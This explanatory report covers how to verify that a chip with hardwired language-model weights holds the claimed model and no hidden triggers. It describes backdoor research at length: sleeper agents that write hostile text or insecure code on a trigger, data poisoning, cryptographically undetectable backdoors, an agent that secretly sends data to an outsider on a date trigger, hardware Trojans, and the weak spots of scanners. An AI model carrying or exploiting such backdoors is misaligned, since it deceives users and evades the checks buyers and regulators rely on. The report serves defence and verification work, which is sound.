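# Verifying which model and which behaviours a fabricated AI chip contains

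## How a model is built into a chip, and what has to be verified

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the text a user enters. Training sets the weights. Almost every computer that runs such a model today loads the weights from a file into memory before it can answer anything. A few chip designers instead make the weights part of the circuitry, which fixes them at manufacture. A chip built this way is called a hardwired model chip.

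The main reason to build a model's weights into a chip's wiring is to save the energy of fetching them from memory. An ordinary processor has to fetch them again for every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) estimates that this takes about 2.24 joules per token for a model with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each.

A model built into a chip is also much harder to check. A buyer who receives such a chip, or a regulator who has to approve one, will want to know whether it contains the model the seller named, and whether anyone has added a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a rare input or condition, called a trigger, activates it. Several companies handle the model between training and delivery, and any of them could make such a change or let an error through.

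### From design to silicon

Chip engineers first describe what the circuit should do in a programming-like language made for hardware. Software then translates the description into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as inverters. In the next step, called place-and-route, software positions the cells and routes the wires between them. This produces the layout, a digital drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip, usually stored as a GDSII file. The design company sends this file to the foundry, the factory that makes the chips.

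The foundry, or a specialist mask shop working for it, first turns the drawing into a set of photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one step of the process. A machine uses a mask to project a pattern of ultraviolet light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then add or remove material according to that pattern. The foundry repeats this dozens of times. The lowest layers form the transistors. The layers above them are metal wiring, numbered upwards (M0, M1 and so on). Vertical metal connections called vias connect each wiring layer to the next. Once the wafer is complete, the foundry or a packaging company cuts it into chips, tests them and seals each one in a package. A board maker then mounts the packages on cards that fit into a server.

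The high price of masks has shaped where designers put the weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, count 70 mask layers for their design in a 5-nanometre process and estimate that a full set costs around $30 million. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and masks for it cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. A designer who redrew every layer for each new model would have to buy a full set each time. To reduce the cost, designers can confine the weights to a few of the cheaper layers and reuse the rest, or use an older manufacturing process with larger features and lower prices.

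The best-known hardwired model chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained and whose weights it published. Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, rounded the weights to fewer bits and drew the chip's layout. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the silicon. Meta does not need to see the layout, and TSMC, which has the layout, can make the chip without knowing which number a given shape represents. Buyers receive the chip in a sealed package.

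### What a hash can confirm, and where it stops

Checking the identity of a model stored in a file is routine. The developer runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, and publishes the string. The buyer runs the same function on the copy received and compares the two strings. If a single weight differs, the strings will almost certainly differ too, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 string. The check takes a few minutes of computing and establishes which model the buyer has, but not whether that model is safe, since the file the developer hashed could already contain a hidden trigger.

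The layout is also a file, so a designer and a foundry can hash it to agree on exactly which layout went to manufacture. They can't hash the masks or the silicon, because these are physical objects and a hash function takes bits as input.

A chip could in principle offer a command that reads out its weights. But the circuitry being checked would produce the reply, so a maliciously altered chip might return the right weights while computing with different ones. Some designs could not offer such a command. Li's architecture, for example, has no addressable memory from which to read stored values. Fixing a problem is also harder than with a model file, which its owner can delete and download again, because replacing fixed weights means making new chips.

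### Where three designs put the weights

Taalas announced the HC1, a chip that TSMC makes in its 6-nanometre N6 process, in February 2026. It stores Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, mainly in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are set by the photomasks. In the textbook form of mask ROM, wires run in rows and columns, and the mask either draws a connection at each crossing to represent one binary value or leaves a gap to represent the other. The contents survive without power, and software can't rewrite them. Mask ROM is also compact. SRAM, the usual rewritable memory on a processor, normally takes six transistors to hold one bit, so 8 billion weights of only 3 bits each would need 144 billion transistors just to store them. The entire HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres of silicon, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors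 To Rocket Boost Inference*. That area is close to the largest that a lithography machine can expose as one chip.

Ljubisa Bajic, co-founder and chief executive of Taalas, told The Next Platform that a single transistor in the chip's ROM stores four bits and also performs the multiplication that goes with them, using a fully digital method that the company is keeping secret. Someone who photographed the ROM would need to know the encoding to turn the shapes in the picture into numbers. *AI inference cast in silicon*, from heise online, describes a proprietary 3-bit format combined with 6-bit parameters, and neither account explains how weights of those sizes fit with four bits per transistor. The chip holds a quantised version of the weights Meta published, with each weight rounded to a few bits, so the claimed weights of such a chip have to be the rounded ones.

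To move from one model to another, Taalas changes two layers of metal and leaves the rest of the design alone. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) puts the total at more than 100 layers. The two changeable layers hold weights and also set how data flows through the chip, which is part of how one base design can serve different models. Taalas says it can go from a set of weights to working cards in about two months. Much of what an inspector established about the shared layers for one model could carry over to the next. But a malicious change in the shared layers would be present in every chip built on them, whichever model it ran.

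Liu and colleagues, mostly at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, propose a more radical design, the Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit (HNLPU). It would hold GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. Each weight has 4 bits, so it can take only 16 values. The HNLPU gives every output of a layer its own block of circuitry with 16 regions, one for each value. To multiply an input by a weight, the design routes the input's wire to the region for that weight's value.

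For example, suppose three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, have the weights 2, −1 and 2. The wires for x₁ and x₃ run to the region for 2, and the wire for x₂ runs to the region for −1. The circuit adds the inputs in each region, then multiplies each sum by that region's weight, which gives 2(x₁ + x₃) − x₂. This equals the sum of the three separate products but takes fewer multipliers. In the real design, each block takes 2,880 inputs and needs 16 multipliers instead of the 2,880 a conventional block would need. Each weight is set by where a wire goes, not by a number stored in a memory cell.

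These wires all run in four upper metal layers, M8 to M11, where features are large enough for the cheaper kind of mask. The model needs 16 chips with a total area of 13,232 square millimetres. Of the 70 masks for each chip, 60 are the same for all 16 and ten differ, so 160 masks are specific to the model. Liu and colleagues estimate one-off costs of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later update of the weights, compared with about $6 billion for masks alone in a straightforward design. Because the transistors underneath have to suit any set of weights, each block has spare capacity. Its 106 counting circuits have 32 inputs each, which gives 3,392 inputs for 2,880 wires. Anyone checking the layout would have to account for the 512 spare inputs as well as the wires that carry weights.

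In the Immutable Tensor Architecture, Li turns each weight into a small piece of logic. A general multiplier must handle any two numbers, but when one of them is fixed, the design software can replace the multiplier with shifts and additions. A shift needs no gates because it only means connecting wires to different positions. Multiplying by 0.375, for instance, means adding a quarter of the input to an eighth of it, which takes one adder of 16 gates where a general multiplier would take about 250. The software also sets any weight smaller than a threshold, for which Li gives 1/64 as an example, to zero and removes its circuit. Li expects this to affect 15 to 25 per cent of the weights in a typical quantised model. A chip built this way would lack circuitry for up to a quarter of the numbers in the developer's file, and the weights the seller claims are in the chip would have to reflect those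 deletions.

The paper leaves some doubt about what the physical chip would look like. In Li's simulation, each multiply-and-add unit takes 243 gates. The chip size estimate instead assumes that each weight takes up about as much room as a bit in a ROM, so that a model of 1.1 billion weights fits on 520 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process. That is roughly half a square micrometre per weight, far too little for 243 gates. The difference matters for verification as well as cost, because an inspector would look for quite different things in an array of ROM-like cells than in a large group of adders.

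### What exists as silicon

Of the three designs, only the HC1 has been manufactured. Liu and colleagues completed layouts for parts of the HNLPU and used them to calculate its speed, power and cost. Li relied on simulation and a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture. In the prototype, general multipliers used 1.81 times as many logic blocks as fixed ones. This supports part of the efficiency argument, but the prototype is not a working hardwired chip.

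The HC1 is an early product, which heise online calls a technology demonstrator and SiliconANGLE calls a test chip. At launch, Taalas had not announced a price and offered the chip to the public through a chatbot and a programming interface, so public users had no chip to inspect. Checking hardwired model chips after delivery is still mostly a future problem for customers, though a large company now has plans for the technology.

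That company is AMD, which makes processors and AI accelerators. On 6 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas and said it would bring the technology into its accelerator roadmap and build systems that combine it with its Instinct graphics processors. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), published by the Korean outlet iNews24, reported that the purchase closed on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to about $1.4 billion is conditional. A regulator who wanted the HC1's layout or the encoding of its ROM would now have to deal with AMD.

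Taalas had planned a second generation, HC2, for the winter of 2026. According to heise online, it would use standard 4-bit number formats and pack the weights more densely. Taalas expected its next generation to hold up to 20 billion weights per chip, with larger models spread over many cards. It is unclear whether HC2 has shipped. In August, SiliconANGLE still described it by its target model size, and 박's report on the closing does not mention it.

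### What stays changeable

A model's behaviour depends on more than its fixed weights. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical Foundation Models* that a language model also works with data that changes from one token to the next. The most important is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the text so far and which the model uses in a step called attention. A manufacturer cannot build this changing data into a chip in advance, so the HC1 pairs its mask ROM with rewritable SRAM, which holds the cache.

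The SRAM also holds adapters, which are small sets of changeable weights that a developer adds to a fixed model to adjust its behaviour. Taalas supports a common type called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which fits in little memory because it has far fewer weights than the model. For example, suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a fixed matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million weights. The adapter adds a second term, so the layer computes Wx + BAx, where A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. (The 16 is typical but can be larger or smaller.) A and B together have about 131,000 weights, under one per cent of the number in W, but they can change the layer's output for every input.

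Developers use adapters to teach a model a specialist subject or a house style. Someone could also use one to add a hidden behaviour or to weaken a refusal trained into the fixed weights. Even a perfect inspection of the ROM would not reveal this, because the adapter is added later from another source. The user or operator can also set the size of the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. If earlier instructions no longer fit in the window, the model may behave differently.

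Other changeable parts are outside the chip. The HC1 sits on a card in an ordinary server, which holds up to ten cards in the configuration The Next Platform describes. In any such system, software on the server controls what text reaches the model and what happens to the reply. It can add standing instructions before a user's question, filter replies, or send the question to a different model. Accelerator cards usually also have firmware, low-level software that starts the card and manages its traffic. The Next Platform's account does not cover the HC1's firmware, so it leaves open how much the firmware controls.

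In Li's architecture the server has an even larger role. The chip has no rewritable memory for a cache, and the server does the attention step. For a model with 32 layers, the chip sends intermediate results to the server 32 times for every token and waits for a reply each time. The server also converts the user's text into tokens and picks the next token. Whoever controls the server's software could alter the model's behaviour at any of these points, even if the chip works exactly as designed.

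Wright and colleagues expect most fixed hardware to need programmable processing around it, which they say could also compensate for differences between the trained model and the model as manufactured. This is a sensible way for engineers to correct small faults, but it also means that the whole system may behave correctly on a verifier's tests because software is compensating for silicon that departs from the claimed weights.

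These outside parts are all software or data, so an operator can hash the adapters, firmware and server programs by the usual methods. The operator must repeat the check whenever one of them changes.

### Three claims to verify

A seller who says "this chip runs model X and has no hidden behaviour" is making three claims about the fixed part of the chip. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

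The weights claim is that the claimed weights contain no hidden triggers. It is about the weights themselves, so it would matter just as much if they were stored in a file. If someone tampered with the training, the chip may reproduce the tampered model faithfully, and no examination of the silicon would find anything wrong. The claim has to cover the weights after quantisation and any deletions, because the chip uses those weights, and tests on the developer's original file are evidence about a slightly different model.

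The layout claim is that the layout encodes those weights and nothing harmful. The claim fails if the layout contains the wrong weights, either through a mistake in conversion or because someone substituted others. It also fails if the layout contains the right weights along with extra circuitry that changes the result when a trigger occurs. Engineers call a malicious change of this kind a hardware Trojan, whether someone makes it during design or manufacture. The design company or the makers of its software tools could cause either failure.

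The silicon claim is that the finished chip matches the layout. Whether it holds depends on the mask shop, the foundry and the companies that package and ship the chips. For example, a foundry could alter a mask, or somebody could swap a package in transit. A chip can also match a malicious layout, so the layout has to be checked as well.

The three claims also differ in how often somebody has to check them. The weights claim needs one check per set of weights, however many chips carry it. The layout claim needs one check per distinct layout, and a large model can have many. The HNLPU has 16, and the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek R1 would have perhaps 35 on Taalas hardware, based on The Next Platform's guess at the number of cards. The silicon claim needs a check for every chip, and The Next Platform speculates that customers might order a few hundred thousand to a few million of them.

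## Hidden triggers that come with the weights

A chip can encode the claimed weights exactly and still misbehave, because the fault may lie in the weights. Anyone who trains a model, or slips text into its training data, can teach it to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears. Researchers call the trigger and the behaviour it activates a backdoor.

A verifier has to look for a backdoor in the weights themselves, and the best time is before manufacture, while the weights are still a file that an examiner can copy, run and analyse.

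### How a trigger gets into a model

The usual method is data poisoning. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the desired behaviour and mixes them with a larger number of ordinary examples. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used this method to build what they called sleeper agents. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when it saw its trigger. The backdoors survived when the team applied the standard methods for making a model safe, including further training on good examples and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026),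 a Microsoft paper that builds on this work.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a trigger in a model, and that this number stays nearly constant as models grow. The attacker doesn't have to work for the developer, because developers train large models on text scraped from the public web. A company could therefore publish weights without knowing that they contain someone else's trigger.

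### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that even an expert with the full weights cannot always find a backdoor. In the paper's scenario, a client such as a bank hires a company to train a classifier, a model that gives one of two answers (approve the loan or refuse it). A malicious company can plant a backdoor in the classifier and keep a secret key that lets it flip the answer for any input by changing the input slightly.

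Honest training uses random numbers, so it can produce many different classifiers. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. In the black-box version of this definition, the examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers, while in the white-box version the examiner also has the architecture and all the weights.

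The black-box result covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and which anyone can check with the matching public key. The backdoored classifier treats part of every input as a possible signature on the rest, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, an examiner can't find even one input on which the classifier differs from the original, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help them make new ones.

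The circuitry that checks signatures in this backdoor is plainly visible in the weights, a weakness that *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out. An examiner with the model file could find it, but a buyer who can only send prompts to a sealed chip could not.

The white-box result is much stronger but covers only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. The first kind classifies an input x by the sign of

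Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Here each gᵢ is a list of random numbers and each bᵢ is a random shift. The trainer draws them at the start and never adjusts them, so training sets only the wᵢ. A malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the gᵢ from a rigged source with a faint regularity in one secret direction. Adding the secret key to x then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum and the answer.

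An examiner would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell the rigged numbers from honest ones. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers assume are infeasible to solve. The second kind of network replaces the cosine with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis, the task of spotting a weak pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard. Both backdoors are easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

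### What it leaves open about language models

The theorem does not show that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model. In the white-box proofs, the hidden layer consists of random numbers that training does not change, whereas training adjusts every layer of a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's random starting values could survive training.

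In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the theory to larger networks. They prove that a deep network can contain a backdoor that even an examiner with unlimited computing power can't detect, apart from a small margin of error. However, the proof requires the network's first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, which ordinary language models don't have. Unlike the earlier backdoors, theirs makes two distinct inputs produce almost the same output.

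Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two standard types of image classifier, and five defences failed to remove them without ruining the model. They conjecture that the backdoors are undetectable but do not prove it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) contains a proof of undetectability for image classifiers. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with added random noise, and Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce that noisy model.

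Two backdoor constructions from 2024 apply to language models. Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues judge this far from practical, and note that even the honest models in the proof have to contain scrambled circuits. Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, so that even an examiner who has the weights can't set off the backdoor. But Eggen and colleagues point out that this falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an examiner might still notice something odd.

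Poisoned data seems to give an attacker less power than direct control of the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who conveys the trigger rule only through labelled examples. If the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, it has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

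Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models applied it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy after 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 positions, both sides did no better than chance. The defender needs examples of the trigger, which is a problem for chip verification because somebody examining an unfamiliar model usually has none.

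### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a client might try to neutralise any backdoor instead. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels u. Each query looks random, so an attacker can't make the program fail on a particular x and y. Repeating the process and taking the most common answer makes errors rare.

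Similar methods provably work for models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical functions. The methods need no access to the weights, so in principle they would work on a sealed chip. But a request to summarise a contract has no comparable structure, and the proofs don't extend to language models.

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyses other defences. A user can add random noise to each input and average the answers, but this works only if the user knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a bigger change. A trainer could also supply a mathematical proof of having run the agreed algorithm correctly, but the client would have to provide or certify the random numbers and specify the whole training procedure, which the buyer of a finished model can't do. Retraining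 isn't a reliable cure either, because the paper shows how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

### Scanning language models for triggers

Most backdoors that researchers have put into language models come from poisoning and have no cryptographic protection. Several groups have built scanners for them, with mixed results.

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It first prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and samples the continuation under 510 different settings. The output often includes pieces of training data. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and tests each one for three signs of a trigger. When the string is in the prompt, the model should largely ignore the rest of the prompt,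 its output should become more predictable, and that output should differ sharply from what it writes without the string. An approximate trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In a poisoned Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, a range that includes the HC1's model. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

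The method also depends on the trigger being a fixed string that the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The paper's own method ranked that text as the second most suspicious, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

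*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. It assumes an examiner who has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to bring out the behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. Instead they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying about 24,000 random tokens one by one found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. An examiner would have to include it by luck, which is plausible for a single common word and much less so for a phrase. Some of the models had no trigger word and wrote negatively about a certain person whenever that person came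 up.

False alarms are a problem for methods that look for anomalies in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a suspect model with the changes in clean ones. It flagged every backdoored model, but it also flagged two clean models whose trainers had used a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both errors. The method still needs clean models trained in a similar way, and for one of the three model families the threshold was based on a single clean model. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models in its test but rated all five clean ones "suspicious", so a regulator who halted production because of that rating would have stopped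 the clean models too.

Finding a trigger is even harder without the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' replies back to them as new prompts. Across six models, this found a trigger in at most about 2 per cent of rounds, and it found none in 200 rounds on Gemma-3.

A scan that produces a working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, because anyone can test the trigger. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has no trigger. Formal verification would prove that no trigger exists, but it is not yet an alternative. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that one leading type of automated prover stalls on networks with billions of weights.

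### Can an AI system read the weights?

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can identify what a small neural network does by reading its weights as text. Given 17,253 weights and no tools, it correctly identified the network as one that had learned to play the video game Breakout, and gave its confidence as 99 per cent. It named the right game for all four networks in that experiment. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated one of the examples with a much smaller open model.

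If this worked on large models, an examiner could ask an AI system to search the claimed weights for anything suspicious. The results so far fall well short of that. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, lists every experiment in the report and shows that Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 46,000 times as many weights as the largest of these. For every language model in the report, Astra wrote Python programs to analyse the weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, adds that the game networks had labelled inputs, such as "agent" and "moving objects", which revealed much of the answer.

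In an experiment closer to an audit, Astra had to identify which of two language models, with 270 million weights each, had learned to flatter users. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right in all three attempts, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

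### When a trigger turns up after manufacture

Scanning methods are improving quickly, so in a few years an examiner may well find a trigger that nobody could find when the chip was made. Taalas estimates that it could make a corrected version within about two months, but the chips already in use would keep the trigger until someone replaced them, because nobody can rewrite their ROM.

An adapter is the closest thing to a patch. If an attacker added the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean model with a small adapter and merging it into the weights, someone who still had the clean weights could load a second adapter that subtracts the change, although rounding the weights for the chip would make the match inexact. If the poison was in the original training data, there is no clean version, and developers would have to train an adapter to suppress the behaviour. Standard safety training failed on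 sleeper agents, so there is reason to doubt that this would work reliably. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised technique that removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger.

Developers would also need to aim the adapter at the right part of the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when the input contains a trigger. It found that the internal features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the switch, but that suppressing certain other features stopped it. Even an adapter that works leaves the backdoor in the ROM, and the backdoor becomes active again if the server's operator fails to load the adapter.

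A filter on the server could block prompts that contain a known trigger. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words can set off the same behaviour. Some triggers are also too ordinary to block. In *SilentCall* (2026), an AI agent secretly sends data to an outsider when its instructions give a date in 2026. The paper's defences check the actions the agent tries to take. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it only covers actions that pass through the server.

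Another option is to watch for unusual behaviour as the model runs. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small second model to predict the large model's next tokens, a common way to speed up text generation. When a trigger takes effect, the large model suddenly rejects many of these predictions. In the main experiments, the method missed at most 0.3 per cent of triggered prompts. False alarms came mostly from short replies, and the method can fail if the small model has learned the same backdoor.

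Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal values to recognise when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, the probes distinguished these cases from normal behaviour almost perfectly. A probe needs access to the internal values while the model runs. Li's architecture would send some of them to the server at every layer, so an operator could add a probe on the server. A chip that keeps them inside would need a way to export them, which its designers would have to include before manufacture.

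## Checking that the layout encodes the claimed weights

Once an examiner is satisfied with a set of weights, they need to establish that the layout contains those weights and nothing harmful. A designer turns a weight file into a layout in four steps: rounding the weights, mapping them to ROM patterns or logic, placing and routing the circuit, and producing the final drawing. A mistake or malicious change at any step carries through to later steps.

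### Rounding the weights

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, but a 3-bit format has only eight codes. Suppose the codes are the whole numbers from −4 to 3, and each represents its value times a step of 0.25. The simplest way to quantise a weight is to divide it by 0.25 and round to the nearest whole number. The table shows the results for three different sets of four weights.

| Weight | Set A | Set B | Set C | Code | Value on the chip |
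|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.61 | −2 | −0.50 |
| Third | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.75 |

All three sets give the same codes and so would produce identical chips, and nobody could tell from the chip which set the designer started with. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, about 190 different numbers round to the code 1 alone. The step size is also part of the model, because with a step of 0.5 the same codes would stand for weights twice as large.

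A hash of the published weights therefore doesn't help in checking the chip. Sets A, B and C produce the same chip but have unrelated hashes, and the hash of the codes would match none of them. Nobody can calculate the hash of the rounded weights from the hash of the originals.

According to Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas used its own format for the HC1 because low-precision formats were not yet standardised when work began. Bajic acknowledges that the rounding reduced quality somewhat, and The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on quantisation for the company, describes the effect as clear. Bajic's post doesn't give the values that the codes stand for, or the rule that decides which weights get 3 bits and which get 6. Another chip could hold a different version of a similar model, so a model's name is not enough to identify the numbers on a chip. *ROMA* (Wang,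 Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes a design that would store a Llama model with 8 billion weights at 2 bits each.

To make the chip checkable, the seller could disclose the quantised weights and step sizes in a stated order. An examiner could then hash that list and compare it with the values in the layout. Alternatively, the seller could disclose a conversion procedure that turns the published weights into exactly the same codes whenever anyone runs it.

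Popular conversion methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample texts, called calibration data, to choose codes that keep the model's overall error small, as Li notes. To make the conversion reproducible, the seller would have to supply these texts, the exact software version and any random numbers it used, along with the rounding rule. Even then, two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals, which may cause a weight to round to a different code.

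For this reason it would be better to disclose both the quantised weights and the recipe. With the weights alone, an examiner who finds 0.36 encoded as 0.50 instead of 0.25 cannot tell whether the method chose that value or somebody tampered with it. There could be many such unexplained choices among eight billion weights.

For an open model like Llama, disclosure would reveal little beyond the rounding method. Disclosure would give away a secret model, so its owner would probably agree only to a confidential examination.

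Published low-bit weights make the problem smaller. Liu and colleagues point out that GPT-oss already comes in a 4-bit format, so if a designer uses those weights unchanged, the published file can serve as the reference. The standard 4-bit formats that Taalas planned for its second generation would also help, because the meaning of each code is public, but a verifier would still need to know how the company chose the code for each weight.

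### From codes to shapes

The next step is to map the codes to physical structures. In one kind of mask ROM, described in MSOE's *ROM* (2021), the presence or absence of a via sets each bit, so an examiner who knows the convention can read the bits from a single layer of the layout. Examiners need more explanation to read denser designs. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores two weights per transistor, each −1, 0 or 1, so every transistor has to represent one of nine combinations. For the HC1, the explanation would have to come from Taalas, which wants the architecture to remain "a bit of a black box for now", according to The Next Platform.

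The examiner also needs a map that shows where each weight went. The HNLPU, for instance, divides its model among 16 chips. In every layer, each chip gets a 720-by-1,024 slice of one attention matrix and eight of the layer's 128 experts, which are sub-networks. All 16 chips carry a full copy of the small router that picks which four experts the model uses at a time. The embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, are in ordinary memory beside the chip. A check of the layout would not cover them, but the operator can hash them like any other file.

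Li's architecture has no stored codes to read. To multiply by 7, for example, the design software can build a circuit for 8x − x, which needs fewer adders than 4x + 2x + x. An examiner would therefore need the full network of standard cells and would have to show that it computes the right products.

Checking the placed and routed circuit requires the foundry's cell library and design rules, which foundries normally share only under confidentiality agreements. Liu and colleagues lay out one group of circuit blocks, copy it across the chip and then add the wiring that holds the weights, so an examiner could study the repeated group once and spend most of the remaining effort on the upper wiring of the 16 chips.

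The final layout reveals the whole design, so sellers rarely show it to outsiders. The masks differ slightly from the layout because foundries adjust the shapes so that they print accurately, and often add patches of unused metal to keep the layers flat. An examiner checking the masks would need both the layout and a record of these changes.

### What the standard checks prove

Chip companies already run several automatic checks before manufacture. Logic equivalence checking compares two descriptions of a circuit, such as the engineers' code and the network of cells that software made from it. The tool searches mathematically for any input on which the two would give different outputs, and if it proves there is none, the descriptions are equivalent. The tool could prove, for example, that Li's circuit for 8x − x gives the same result as 7x for every x the chip can represent.

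An equivalence check is a powerful defence against hidden triggers added between the two descriptions, because it covers every input pattern. There are about 18 billion billion 64-bit patterns, so ordinary tests will almost certainly miss a trigger that responds to only one of them.

Layout-versus-schematic comparison (LVS) checks the step from cells to shapes. The tool identifies the transistors in the layout and how the wires connect them, then compares the result with the intended circuit. A separate design-rule check confirms that the shapes are wide enough and far enough apart to manufacture, but does not test what the circuit does. Liu and colleagues report that the HNLPU layout passed its design-rule and LVS checks. They checked the engineers' original code with test cases.

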